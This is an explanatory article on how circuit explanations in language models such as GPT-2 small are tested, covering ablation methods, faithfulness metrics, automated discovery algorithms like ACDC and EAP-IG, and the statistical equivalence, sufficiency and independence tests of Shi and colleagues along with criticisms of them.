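# Tests of circuit explanations in language models: faithfulness, independence, minimality and the criticisms of them

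## What a circuit is and how one is tested

In research on language models, a circuit is a small part of a model's internal computation that researchers claim is responsible for one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out, component by component, which algorithm a trained network runs. Even a small language model has too many parts for anyone to follow at once, so researchers study circuits instead. This is only safe if the circuit really is responsible for the behaviour. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) warn that a circuit that behaves differently from the whole model can mislead the people who study it. Proposed circuits therefore have to pass tests, which rely on a few definitions.

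### The model as a graph

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and usually a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token's position separately. These components all read from the residual stream, a running total of vectors at each position, and add their output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine how likely each token is to come next.

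Because the stream is a sum, the input to any component is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote. The model can therefore be drawn as a computational graph. Its nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers, together with the input and the output, and each edge carries one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, is the usual subject of circuit studies. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 156 components. Its graph has 32,491 edges. The number is so high because each head has three separate inputs, the query, key and value, each with its own edges. The query and key determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them.

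Edges are a finer unit than nodes. Altering a node's output changes the signal that every later component receives, while altering an edge changes it for only one recipient. For example, MLP 10 in GPT-2 small can influence the output both directly and through MLP 11, and an experiment on the whole node cannot separate the two routes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that two nodes may both matter while the edge between them does not. A still finer analysis would follow every complete path from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

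### Tasks, prompts and ablation

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as a set of prompts with correct answers, together with a score for the model's output. The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analysed in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 across 100,000 such prompts. On a prompt with that difference, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John".

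A circuit is a subgraph of the computational graph, running from input to output, that someone claims is responsible for the behaviour on the task. The rest of the graph is its complement. A subgraph cannot be run on its own, because each head in the circuit still takes in a sum over everything upstream, and most of those incoming edges may lie outside the circuit. Running the circuit therefore requires choosing values to replace what those edges would have carried.

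Ablation replaces an internal signal during a run so that it no longer carries information about the prompt. For example, a head might write "Mary" into the stream at the end of the IOI prompt. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. This is simple but crude, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant. Mean ablation uses that average instead, computed over a set of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, so the replacement still carries the information that a name is due, but not which name.

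Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other prompt. The prompt under study is called the clean prompt, and the other is the corrupted prompt, a near copy changed so that the original answer no longer follows. In Hanna and colleagues' version of IOI, the second "John" becomes a third name: "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". "Mary" is now no better an answer than "John", but the grammar and setting are unchanged. Researchers disagree about which replacement is best, and Miller and colleagues found that a circuit's score depends heavily on the choice.

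With resample ablation, running a circuit goes as follows. The researcher first runs the whole model on the corrupted prompt and stores the output of every node. She then runs it on the clean prompt, but assembles the input to each node $v$ edge by edge:

$$\text{input to } v=\sum_{u}\big[\,i_{uv}\,z_u+(1-i_{uv})\,z'_u\,\big]$$

The sum covers all nodes $u$ with an edge to $v$. The switch $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it is not, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ is its stored output from the corrupted prompt. The experimenter reads the logits at the end. This is an ordinary run on the clean prompt if the circuit contains every edge, and it gives the same output as the corrupted prompt if the circuit contains none. A circuit may contain only one or two per cent of the edges, in which case nearly every signal in the model comes from the corrupted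 prompt and the circuit must still produce "Mary". Flipping all the switches runs the complement, which amounts to removing the circuit from the model.

### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's output matches the whole model's when the researcher ablates the complement. One common measure is the logit difference recovered, where $C$ is the circuit and $M$ the whole model:

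$$\frac{C_{\text{correct}}-C_{\text{incorrect}}}{M_{\text{correct}}-M_{\text{incorrect}}}\times 100\%$$

A score of 100% means the circuit matches the model perfectly, and lower scores mean a worse match. Above 100%, the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the model does. A negative score means the circuit favors the wrong answer.

The other common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens $t$:

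$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,C)=\sum_t M(t)\,\ln\frac{M(t)}{C(t)}$$

Here low is good, and zero means that the two sets of probabilities are identical. An invented example for the IOI prompt, with all tokens other than the two names lumped together, gives an idea of how the measures behave. (The logit difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities.)

| | "Mary" | "John" | Any other token | Logit difference | Recovered (100% is best) | KL divergence (0 is best) |
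|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 2.77 | 100% | 0 |
| Circuit A | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 2.08 | 75% | 0.05 |
| Circuit B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 2.77 | 100% | 0.64 |

Circuit B matches the model's logit difference exactly, because it keeps the odds between the two names at 16 to 1, but it gives most of its probability to words that are neither name. Circuit A is closer to the model overall but further from it on the contrast between the two names, which defines the task. Which circuit should score higher depends on what the researcher wanted to explain.

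The formula for faithfulness also varies between papers. Hanna and colleagues subtract the model's score on the corrupted prompt, so that the result excludes what the model would output anyway. If the model still gave "Mary" twice the probability of "John" on the corrupted prompt, a logit difference of 0.69, circuit A's result would fall from 75% to 67%. Shi and colleagues measure the distance between the circuit's score and the model's, so in their work a lower faithfulness score means a more faithful circuit.

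### How researchers find circuits

Researchers found the first language-model circuits by hand. The basic tool is activation patching, which overwrites one signal with its value from another prompt and measures how far the score moves. Path patching restricts the change to a chosen route through the model. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes it as leaving the rest of the network untouched. Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked back towards the input, looking first for the heads whose direct contribution mattered most, then for the heads that influenced those, and so on.

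Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it replaces the incoming edges one at a time with their corrupted values. If a replacement raises the KL divergence from the whole model by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently removes that edge; otherwise it keeps it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which still uses the method, describes a trade-off in which a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely. ACDC takes a lot of compute because it has to run the model separately for every edge.

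Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids that computation by estimating the effects of all edges at once. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) run the model once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted prompt, then make one backward pass to get gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as a signal changes. They estimate each edge's effect by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the corrupted and clean signals, and the highest-ranking edges form the circuit. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with the signal, which is often untrue. On one small model, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between their estimates and the results of real patching ($R^2=0.27$, where 1 would be perfect agreement). An edge can also matter a good deal even if its gradient is zero at the clean prompt.

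EAP-IG, a version of EAP with integrated gradients introduced by Hanna and colleagues, addresses this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts (five in their experiments) instead of taking it only at the clean one. Its circuits matched the model at least as well as EAP's, and clearly better on many tasks. EAP-IG is still an approximation, and perhaps a poor one in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared circuits of equal size in models above 160 million parameters. Those from EAP-IG recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while those from ACDC recovered 79–99%.

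### The circuits that recur

Most of the literature on testing comes back to the same few examples.

| Task | Model | Example | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | any number from 33 to 99 |
| Docstring | 4-layer model without MLPs | notes on a Python function that have reached the argument after "size" | "shape", the next argument in the function's definition |
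| Induction | 2-layer model | "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" | "ley" |
| Tracr (reverse) | compiled transformer | 0, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Tracr (proportion) | compiled transformer | a, x, b, x | 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 (the share of x so far) |

The IOI circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this information to steer the attention of the name mover heads, a group near the output, away from "John", so that they copy the remaining name. Wang and colleagues also found two kinds of head that complicate later tests. Negative name mover heads make the correct answer less likely, and backup name mover heads copy the name only when the regular ones are disabled.

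*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) describes the Greater-Than circuit. Attention heads pick up the last two digits of the start year, and the MLPs in the last four layers raise the probability of larger numbers. The score is the total probability of the valid end years minus that of the invalid ones. In the corrupted prompts, the start year ends in "01", so almost every end year is valid. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on this task, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and the manual study had already found all 68.

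The other two trained models are much smaller. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, believed they had found most of the core mechanism but reported that their circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance. The Induction circuit uses two kinds of attention head to continue a repeated pattern. The first kind records at each token which token came before it, so in "Dursley", "ley" carries a record of "Durs". When "Durs" appears again, the second kind uses that record to locate "ley" and copy it.

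In all four cases the true circuit is unknown, so when a circuit fails a test, the fault may lie with the circuit or the test. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short readable program directly into the weights of a transformer, with no training, so researchers know the algorithm beforehand and can check a test against it. Lindner and colleagues concede that such models are unrealistic and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way. A test that gives wrong results on these models is suspect, but success there doesn't guarantee that it will work on a trained network.

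### What the tests have to establish

Calling a subgraph the circuit for a task means claiming that it can do the task alone, that the rest of the model cannot, and that it contains nothing unnecessary. Wang and colleagues proposed the first such criteria for a language-model circuit: faithfulness, completeness (the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task) and minimality. Shi and colleagues later turned similar requirements into formal statistical tests.

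None of the claims is worth much without the others. The whole model, treated as a circuit, is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. Or suppose, as Wang and colleagues do, that a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them would match the model's output but miss half of what the model does. Removing the circuit would reveal the omission, because the other mechanism would still produce the answer. The Greater-Than paper reports both checks. With the rest of the model on corrupted prompts, the circuit kept 89.5% of the model's score. With the circuit on corrupted prompts and the rest on normal ones, the score fell to −36.6% on a scale from −100% to 100%, where higher is better. The negative score means the model now gave impossible years more probability than possible ones.

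Numbers like these may partly reflect chance, so researchers use statistical tests. A test starts from a null hypothesis, a default statement that the data may contradict. Suppose a researcher suspects that her circuit is more faithful than random ones. She draws 100 random circuits from a pool of the model's circuits, called the reference distribution. Her null hypothesis is that the candidate beats at most 90% of that pool. Suppose it beats 97 of the 100. If its true rate were 90%, the probability of a result at least this good would be about 0.008, or 0.8%. This is the p-value, which is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. She rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a significance level fixed in advance, commonly 0.05. If the candidate had beaten only 95, the p-value would have been 0.058, and she would not have rejected the null hypothesis at that level.

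Some tests of circuits use a null hypothesis that favors the circuit, for instance that the circuit and the model perform equally well. The circuit passes if the data do not reject this hypothesis. Passing in this way is weaker evidence, because a test on too few prompts will rarely reject the hypothesis even if it is false.

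## Testing whether the circuit performs like the model

Researchers still have to decide whether a circuit's faithfulness score is good enough. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 0.2 for the IOI circuit, where zero would be a perfect match. Shi and colleagues point out that it is unclear what 0.2 means without something to compare it with. They propose an equivalence test, which compares the circuit with the whole model, and a sufficiency test, which compares it with random circuits.

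### Comparing the circuit with the whole model

If a circuit really does what the model does, neither should do better than the other on a typical prompt. To check this, the researcher takes each prompt $x$ with correct answer $y$, scores the outputs of the circuit $C$ and the model $M$, and subtracts:

$$\Delta(x,y)=s(C(x),y)-s(M(x),y)$$

Suppose the model's logit difference on an IOI prompt is 3.5 and the circuit's is 3.1. Then $\Delta$ is −0.4, and the circuit loses on this prompt. It wins wherever $\Delta$ is positive. The null hypothesis is that the circuit wins about half the time:

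$$H_0:\ \left|P(\Delta>0)-\tfrac12\right|<\epsilon$$

Shi and colleagues set the tolerance $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so the null hypothesis covers any true win rate between 40% and 60%. A circuit can therefore fail by outperforming the model too often, as well as by underperforming it too often. For example, an IOI circuit without the negative name mover heads, which make the correct answer less likely, might outperform the model on most prompts and fail for that reason.

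The researcher next counts the wins. If the circuit wins on $w$ of $n$ prompts, the test statistic is $t=|w/n-1/2|$, and the p-value is the probability of a result at least that far from one half:

$$p=\sum_{k:\ |k/n-1/2|\,\ge\, t}\binom{n}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{\,n-k}$$

Each term is the probability of exactly $k$ wins in $n$ prompts for a circuit whose true win rate is 60%. The null hypothesis allows other rates too, but lopsided results are most likely at the edge of the tolerance, so using 60% gives the circuit the benefit of the doubt. (A rate of 40% would give the same p-value.)

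If a circuit wins on 24 of 100 prompts, its win rate is 0.26 away from one half, so the sum includes every outcome with at most 24 wins or at least 76. The sum is about 0.0006, far below the usual significance level of 0.05, so the researcher concludes that the circuit and the model are not equivalent. The table compares this case with three others, using the same formula for all four.

| Circuit's wins | Prompts | $t$ | p-value | Result |
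|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100 | 0.26 | 0.0006 | fails |
| 32 | 100 | 0.18 | 0.06 | passes |
| 2 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.18 | passes |
| 0 (circuit and model always tie) | 50 | 0.50 | below 0.0001 | fails |

None of the four circuits found in trained models passed the test. The Induction circuit beat its model on 3% of inputs, the Greater-Than circuit on 7%, the Docstring circuit on 10% and the IOI circuit on 24%.

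The published results count the two Tracr circuits as passing the equivalence test, although the test was not applied to them. A compiled circuit gives exactly the same output as its model, so $\Delta$ is zero on every prompt and the circuit never wins. The formula counts ties as losses, so it would reject a perfect circuit on the 50 sequences of the Tracr proportion task, as the last row of the table shows. Ties are usually dropped, but here that would leave no prompts. Shi and colleagues therefore report no win rates for Tracr and explain that the test cannot be applied there. They also cite the Tracr results as support for the validity of their tests, but they have no Tracr result for the equivalence test. Every circuit given the equivalence test failed it, so these experiments do not establish that a good circuit would pass.

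### What a pass would show

The equivalence test considers only whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each prompt, not by how much. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 3.5 on every IOI prompt, and a circuit scores 10 on half of the prompts and −3 on the other half. The circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit half of the time, but it passes because it outscores the model on exactly 50% of prompts. Measuring the logit difference recovered would also miss this, because the circuit's average is 3.5 too. Most people would call a circuit that scores 3.49 on every prompt an excellent match, but it fails the test because it never outscores the model.

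Shi and colleagues describe all the circuits except IOI as much worse than the original model, but a win rate of 3% or 10% does not measure how much worse they are. The original hand-built Greater-Than circuit kept 89.5% of the model's score, and a circuit could do that while scoring slightly below the model on every prompt.

Ignoring margins has some advantages. A win rate means the same thing for all four tasks, even though the tasks are scored differently (a logit difference for IOI, a log probability for Induction, a difference in probabilities for Greater-Than). A few extreme prompts cannot dominate it, and the test needs no assumption about how the differences are distributed. But the win rate would need to be reported with a measure of how large the differences are.

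The other weakness is that the null hypothesis assumes an ideal circuit, so a bad circuit can pass if the test uses too few prompts. With 100 prompts, a circuit passes if it wins between 32 and 68 times. A circuit with a true win rate of 30%, well outside the tolerance, would pass about 37% of the time with 100 prompts, about 85% of the time with 10, and almost never with 1,000. Accepting a false null hypothesis in this way is called a Type II error. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often it occurs in their tests.

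One could reverse the burden of proof, as drug trials do when they aim to show that two treatments are equivalent. The null hypothesis would then be that the true win rate lies outside the range from 40% to 60%, and the circuit would pass only if the data rejected it. On 100 prompts, that would require between 49 and 51 wins. Collecting more prompts would make it easier for a good circuit to pass, whereas in the existing test it only makes it harder for a bad one to pass. All four circuits would still have failed the reversed test, because they failed the existing one, which is more lenient. Failing the existing test is evidence that the circuit and the model differ.

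The caption of the paper's main results table almost certainly contains an error. It says that a tick means the null hypothesis was rejected, but the text and appendix treat a tick as a pass. In the equivalence test, as in the independence and minimality tests in the same table, a pass means that the null hypothesis was not rejected. A reader who relied on the caption would read the results backwards and conclude that the Tracr circuits are the only ones that differ from their models. The version that Shi and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2024 has the same caption.

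### Comparing the circuit with random ones

Matching the whole model is a strict requirement for a circuit with one or two per cent of its edges. The sufficiency test requires only that the circuit be more faithful than random circuits. This test does take margins into account. Shi and colleagues average the squared difference between the model's score and the circuit's, so lower is better. The invented circuit that alternates between 10 and −3 would get a poor score of 42.25.

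To build a random circuit, they take a random walk through the graph from input to output, add the edges along that path, and repeat until the circuit has a chosen number of edges. Every random circuit therefore consists of complete routes through the model. They draw 100 of these and apply the same binomial test as in the earlier example of 100 random circuits. In symbols, the null hypothesis is

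$$H_0:\ P\big(F(M,C)<F(M,C^{r})\big)\le q^{*}$$

where $F$ is the averaged squared difference, $C$ is the candidate, $C^{r}$ is a random circuit and $q^{*}$ is 0.9. To pass, the candidate has to beat at least 96 of the 100. Because this null hypothesis counts against the circuit, a small sample makes passing harder.

Passing this test means more when the random circuits are larger. Shi and colleagues describe the test as easy when the random circuits are the same size as the circuit being tested, and they make it harder by adding edges to them. A random circuit with all of the model's edges is the whole model, so no circuit can outperform it. The Docstring and Induction circuits still outperform random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits still outperform those with 90%.

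A small circuit can outperform a random circuit with 90% of the model's edges because the random circuit still leaves out thousands of edges, which then carry signals from the corrupted prompt. If the task depends on a particular set of edges, losing a few can be enough to spoil the output. Suppose, as a simplification, that each edge has an independent 90% chance of being kept. Fewer than one random circuit in a thousand would then contain all 68 edges of the circuit that ACDC found for Greater-Than.

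Shi and colleagues use this reasoning for a further check. If the candidate circuit is responsible for the task, a random circuit should be as faithful only if it contains the candidate. The probability that a random circuit is as faithful as the candidate should therefore equal the probability that it contains the candidate. Shi and colleagues plotted both probabilities against circuit size and found that the curves roughly match. Both candidates beat random circuits of the same size, but the match is closer for Induction than for Docstring, so they conclude that the Induction circuit is closer to the ideal. The figures of 90% and 30% should therefore not be read as a ranking of the circuits, because they also reflect how many edges each circuit has and how large its model is.

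The same circuits therefore pass one test and fail the other, and both results can be correct. The IOI circuit differs measurably from the model but is still far more faithful than expected by chance.

### Scoring a method at many circuit sizes

Both tests need a specific circuit, but methods such as EAP only rank the edges, and the researcher then chooses how many to keep. A method might look good at 500 edges and poor at 200. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, deal with this by scoring each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. At each size they calculate

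$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 means that it does no better than the fully ablated model.

They then plot $f$ against $k$, the fraction of edges kept, and summarise the curve in two ways:

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk\qquad\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

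CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. Mueller and colleagues approximate both areas by joining the ten points with straight lines. When a circuit outperforms the model, one score can improve while the other gets worse. If a method left out the negative name mover heads and so got $f=1.3$ at some size, its CPR would improve but its CMD would get worse. They argue that researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the parts that help with a task, and finding every part that affects it. CPR suits the first goal and CMD the second.

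The benchmark covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. On IOI, EAP-IG got a CMD between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four, compared with 0.69 to 0.75 for random rankings of the edges. The gap was narrower on harder material. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, which Mueller and colleagues ran only on Llama, EAP-IG got 0.22, plain EAP 0.18 and a random ranking 0.74.

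A ranking that recovered nothing until it included the whole model would get a CMD of about 0.75. Random rankings got that score on IOI in GPT-2 small, which suggests that a random half of the model's edges recovers almost nothing, consistent with what Shi and colleagues found. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below 1% of the edges and matched the model perfectly from there up would get about 0.01, and one that needed 10% of the edges would get about 0.07. In GPT-2 small, that difference of about 0.06 separates a circuit of some 325 edges from one of some 3,250.

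The scale hides the difference because the score integrates over $k$ directly. Sizes between 10% and 100% therefore make up nine tenths of the score, but published circuits are usually much smaller. This may partly explain why EAP-IG does best on average in the benchmark but recovered as little as 2% of the model's accuracy at the smaller sizes tested in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, although the tasks and models also differ.

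A method can get a good CMD without finding the right edges. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit and measured how well each method ranked the circuit's edges above the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Patching every edge individually had the best CMD of any method on IOI in GPT-2 small (0.02), but it scored 0.28 on the known circuit, below the 0.44 for a random ranking. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, so the comparison is not quite fair. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) also reports that faithfulness can favour the worse of two circuits of equal size.

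### Random controls in recent studies

Papers that propose new circuits or new ways of finding them now commonly use random circuits as a control. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program to prune the graph of GPT-2 small on twelve tasks, then applied it to seven new ones. He measured faithfulness from the KL divergence, rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than an empty circuit. The program's circuits scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on the new tasks, while random subgraphs with the same number of edges scored 0.00 on all seven.

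This result rules out the possibility that any few hundred edges would do, but not much else. A circuit of 500 edges contains under 2% of the graph. If a random subgraph of that size has its edges scattered over the model, it has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of keeping any given two-edge route from input to output, so most of its edges are not on a complete route. It should therefore score zero, and a mediocre circuit would beat it as easily as an excellent one. Khadka also compared the program's circuits with circuits of equal size made up of the edges that EAP-IG ranked highest. The program's circuits were at least as faithful on nine of ten tasks. This is better evidence that the program had learned something useful, because the rival circuits were good ones.

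*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies the random control on a larger scale. It tests 75 circuits from five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, comparing each circuit with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Every circuit ranks above all 100 of its random sets, a result that would give a p-value of about 0.00003 per circuit in the binomial test of Shi and colleagues. But because all 75 circuits rank first, the control cannot distinguish between them.

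*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a proposed circuit with random sets of attention heads in a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. The circuit keeps 6 of the model's 16 heads and scored 0.953 at telling the classes of jet apart, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and 8 out of 200 did at least as well as the circuit. If that sample is representative, about 320 of the 8,008 possible sets of six would match or beat the circuit. The paper concludes that the circuit performs better than typical sets but is not unique in doing so.

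The result in this example also depends heavily on the quantile. With 192 wins out of 200, the circuit would pass a binomial test at Shi and colleagues' setting of 0.9 ($p\approx0.001$) but fail at 0.95 ($p\approx0.33$). Neither quantile is more correct, so a researcher should choose one before seeing the result.

How the random circuits are drawn also matters. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) gives an example involving the overlap between circuits, not their faithfulness. It compares circuits from two versions of a model, where an overlap of 1 would mean that they share all their edges. On one set of prompts, the overlap was 0.142. Drawing edges uniformly at random gave 0.117, but favouring edges with high importance scores gave 0.137, almost as much as for the real circuits. Similarly, a faithfulness control that draws from plausible edges could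 be harder to beat than one that draws from the whole graph.

All these p-values are valid only if the researcher chose one candidate and one sample size beforehand. Automated discovery seldom meets this condition, since a method may try many circuits and keep the best. If 20 worthless circuits each took an independent test with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is 64%. Testing the best circuit on fresh prompts helps if it passed because of the particular prompts used. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers a way to measure uncertainty during the search. Its estimates are "anytime-valid", meaning the stated error rate holds even if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops at any time. The paper presents this as a complement to Shi and colleagues' tests.

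## Testing what remains when the circuit is removed

A circuit can match the whole model even if it leaves out a second mechanism that does the same job. Researchers therefore also remove the circuit, or pieces of it, and measure how well the rest of the model performs.

### Removing the same parts from the circuit and the model

Wang and colleagues require a complete circuit to keep matching the model when both suffer the same damage. The researcher picks any set of components $K$ from the circuit $C$, ablates it in both the circuit and the model $M$, and compares the results:

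$$\text{incompleteness}(K)=\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

Here $F$ is the average logit difference, and a complete circuit should score low for every $K$. If $K$ is empty, the score is the gap between the circuit and the model. The IOI paper reports this gap as 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56 (not the 0.2 that Shi and colleagues cite). If $K$ is the whole circuit, the score compares a fully ablated model with the complement, and a high score usually means that the complement can still do the task.

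Even counting only whole heads, the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Removing random subsets, or one class of heads at a time, such as all the name mover heads, gave only small scores. The researchers then built subsets greedily, choosing one component at a time to make the score as high as possible, and found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the subsets had in common.

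Strictly, one such subset is enough to show that the circuit is incomplete, but the worst case may be too harsh a test to be useful. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name mover heads. It matched the model more closely than the full circuit, with a gap of only 0.1. The gentler tests, which removed random subsets or whole classes, showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, but the greedy search found similarly high scores for both circuits.

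Sampling a few subsets also gives noisy results. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues scored circuits from five runs of ACDC. With five sampled subsets, the incompleteness score averaged 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.6. With 30 subsets, the standard deviation was still 0.6. They prefer to remove the whole circuit and measure how far the model's output moves, which reduced the standard deviation to 0.13. Higher scores are better on this measure, whereas lower scores are better on Wang and colleagues' measure, although both are called completeness. Removing the whole circuit also tends to give higher scores to larger circuits, so the measure is only fair for comparing circuits of equal size.

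### How a circuit can become complete by losing a part

In a LessWrong forum post, Niels and Iván object that Wang and colleagues' formula does not match the ordinary meaning of "complete". Their example is a model that adds the outputs of three nodes. Node A does the task perfectly, and the other two nodes always output +1 and −1, so they cancel. Removing a node means setting its output to zero.

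| Circuit | Task score | Complete under the formula? |
|---|---|---|
| A, +1 and −1 (the whole model) | 1 | yes |
| A and +1 | 0 | no |
| A | 1 | yes |

The circuit with A and +1 fails because nothing in it cancels the +1. Removing the +1 node makes the circuit complete, although one would expect an incomplete circuit to need an addition. This can happen because the formula includes the case where $K$ is empty, so any circuit that matches the model poorly counts as incomplete, whatever the cause.

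The example depends on zero ablation. With mean or resample ablation, the missing node would keep its constant output of −1, and the circuit with A and +1 would work. But the problem returns if the two nodes output opposite values that change from prompt to prompt, because a value from another prompt would no longer cancel. The formula's result is also defensible, since the circuit leaves out the −1 that the model uses to cancel the +1, and adding it would also repair the circuit. The score correctly indicates a problem, but a researcher cannot tell from it whether to add a component or remove one.

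### The independence test

Shi and colleagues remove the whole circuit at once and test what is left, the complement. They reason that if the circuit alone is responsible for the task, the complement's score on a prompt should be independent of the full model's score on that prompt. This independence is the null hypothesis of their statistical test.

The researcher scores the model and the complement on the same $n$ prompts, which gives two lists of scores, $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and $b_1,\dots,b_n$. She then measures how strongly the lists depend on each other with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is high when pairs of prompts with similar model scores also tend to have similar complement scores. Unlike ordinary correlation, HSIC also detects curved relationships, for instance if the complement did well on the prompts where the model scored highest and lowest but badly on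 those in between.

To calculate it, she first turns each list into a table of similarities between prompts, using a function such as

$$K_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a_i-a_j)^2}{2\rho^2}\right),\qquad L_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(b_i-b_j)^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

The similarity is 1 for equal scores and close to 0 for distant ones, and the bandwidth $\rho$ sets what counts as distant. She then centres each table by subtracting its row and column averages and adding back its overall average. With $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ as the centred tables, a standard estimate is

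$$\text{HSIC}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\,\tilde L_{ij}$$

Suppose the model scores 4, 4, 1 and 1 on four prompts and the complement scores 2, 2, 0 and 0. If any two unequal scores count as completely dissimilar, HSIC is 0.25. If the complement instead scores 2, 0, 2 and 0, HSIC is zero, because knowing the model's score no longer helps predict the complement's.

Some dependence will appear by chance, so the researcher shuffles the model's scores among the prompts, recalculates HSIC, and repeats this many times. Shuffling breaks any real link between the lists. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles with a higher HSIC than the original data. A circuit passes if the p-value is above 0.05, which means only that the test did not detect dependence.

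| Circuit | Ablation | HSIC | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | zero | 0.001 | 0.669 | passes |
| IOI | resample | 0.001 | 0.01 | fails |
| Docstring | resample | 0.001 | 0.01 | fails |
| Greater-Than | resample | 0.000 | 0.000 | fails |

The Induction circuit is the only one of the four to pass, but it is also the only one that Shi and colleagues tested with zero ablation, and they had only 40 text sequences for it. The pass may therefore be partly due to the ablation method or the small sample. The HSIC values also do not measure how much of the mechanism is left in each complement, because they depend on the spread of the scores and the bandwidth. Greater-Than, for example, has the lowest p-value of the four but an HSIC that rounds to zero.

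The two Tracr circuits pass with p-values of 1, which Shi and colleagues count in favour of the test. But a compiled model should give the correct output for every sequence, so its score hardly varies, and a constant score is independent of any other variable. The circuits would therefore have passed even if their complements could do the task.

### Dependence without a leftover mechanism

A circuit can also fail the test because some prompts are harder than others. Suppose removing the Greater-Than circuit leaves a complement that gives all 100 two-digit endings the same probability, whatever the start year. If the start year ends in 02, 97 of the endings are valid and the complement scores 0.94. If the start year ends in 98, only one ending is valid and the complement scores −0.98. The whole model probably does worse on late start years too, since fewer answers are right. The two scores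 would then rise and fall together, and the circuit would fail the test, even though the complement's output doesn't depend on the start year.

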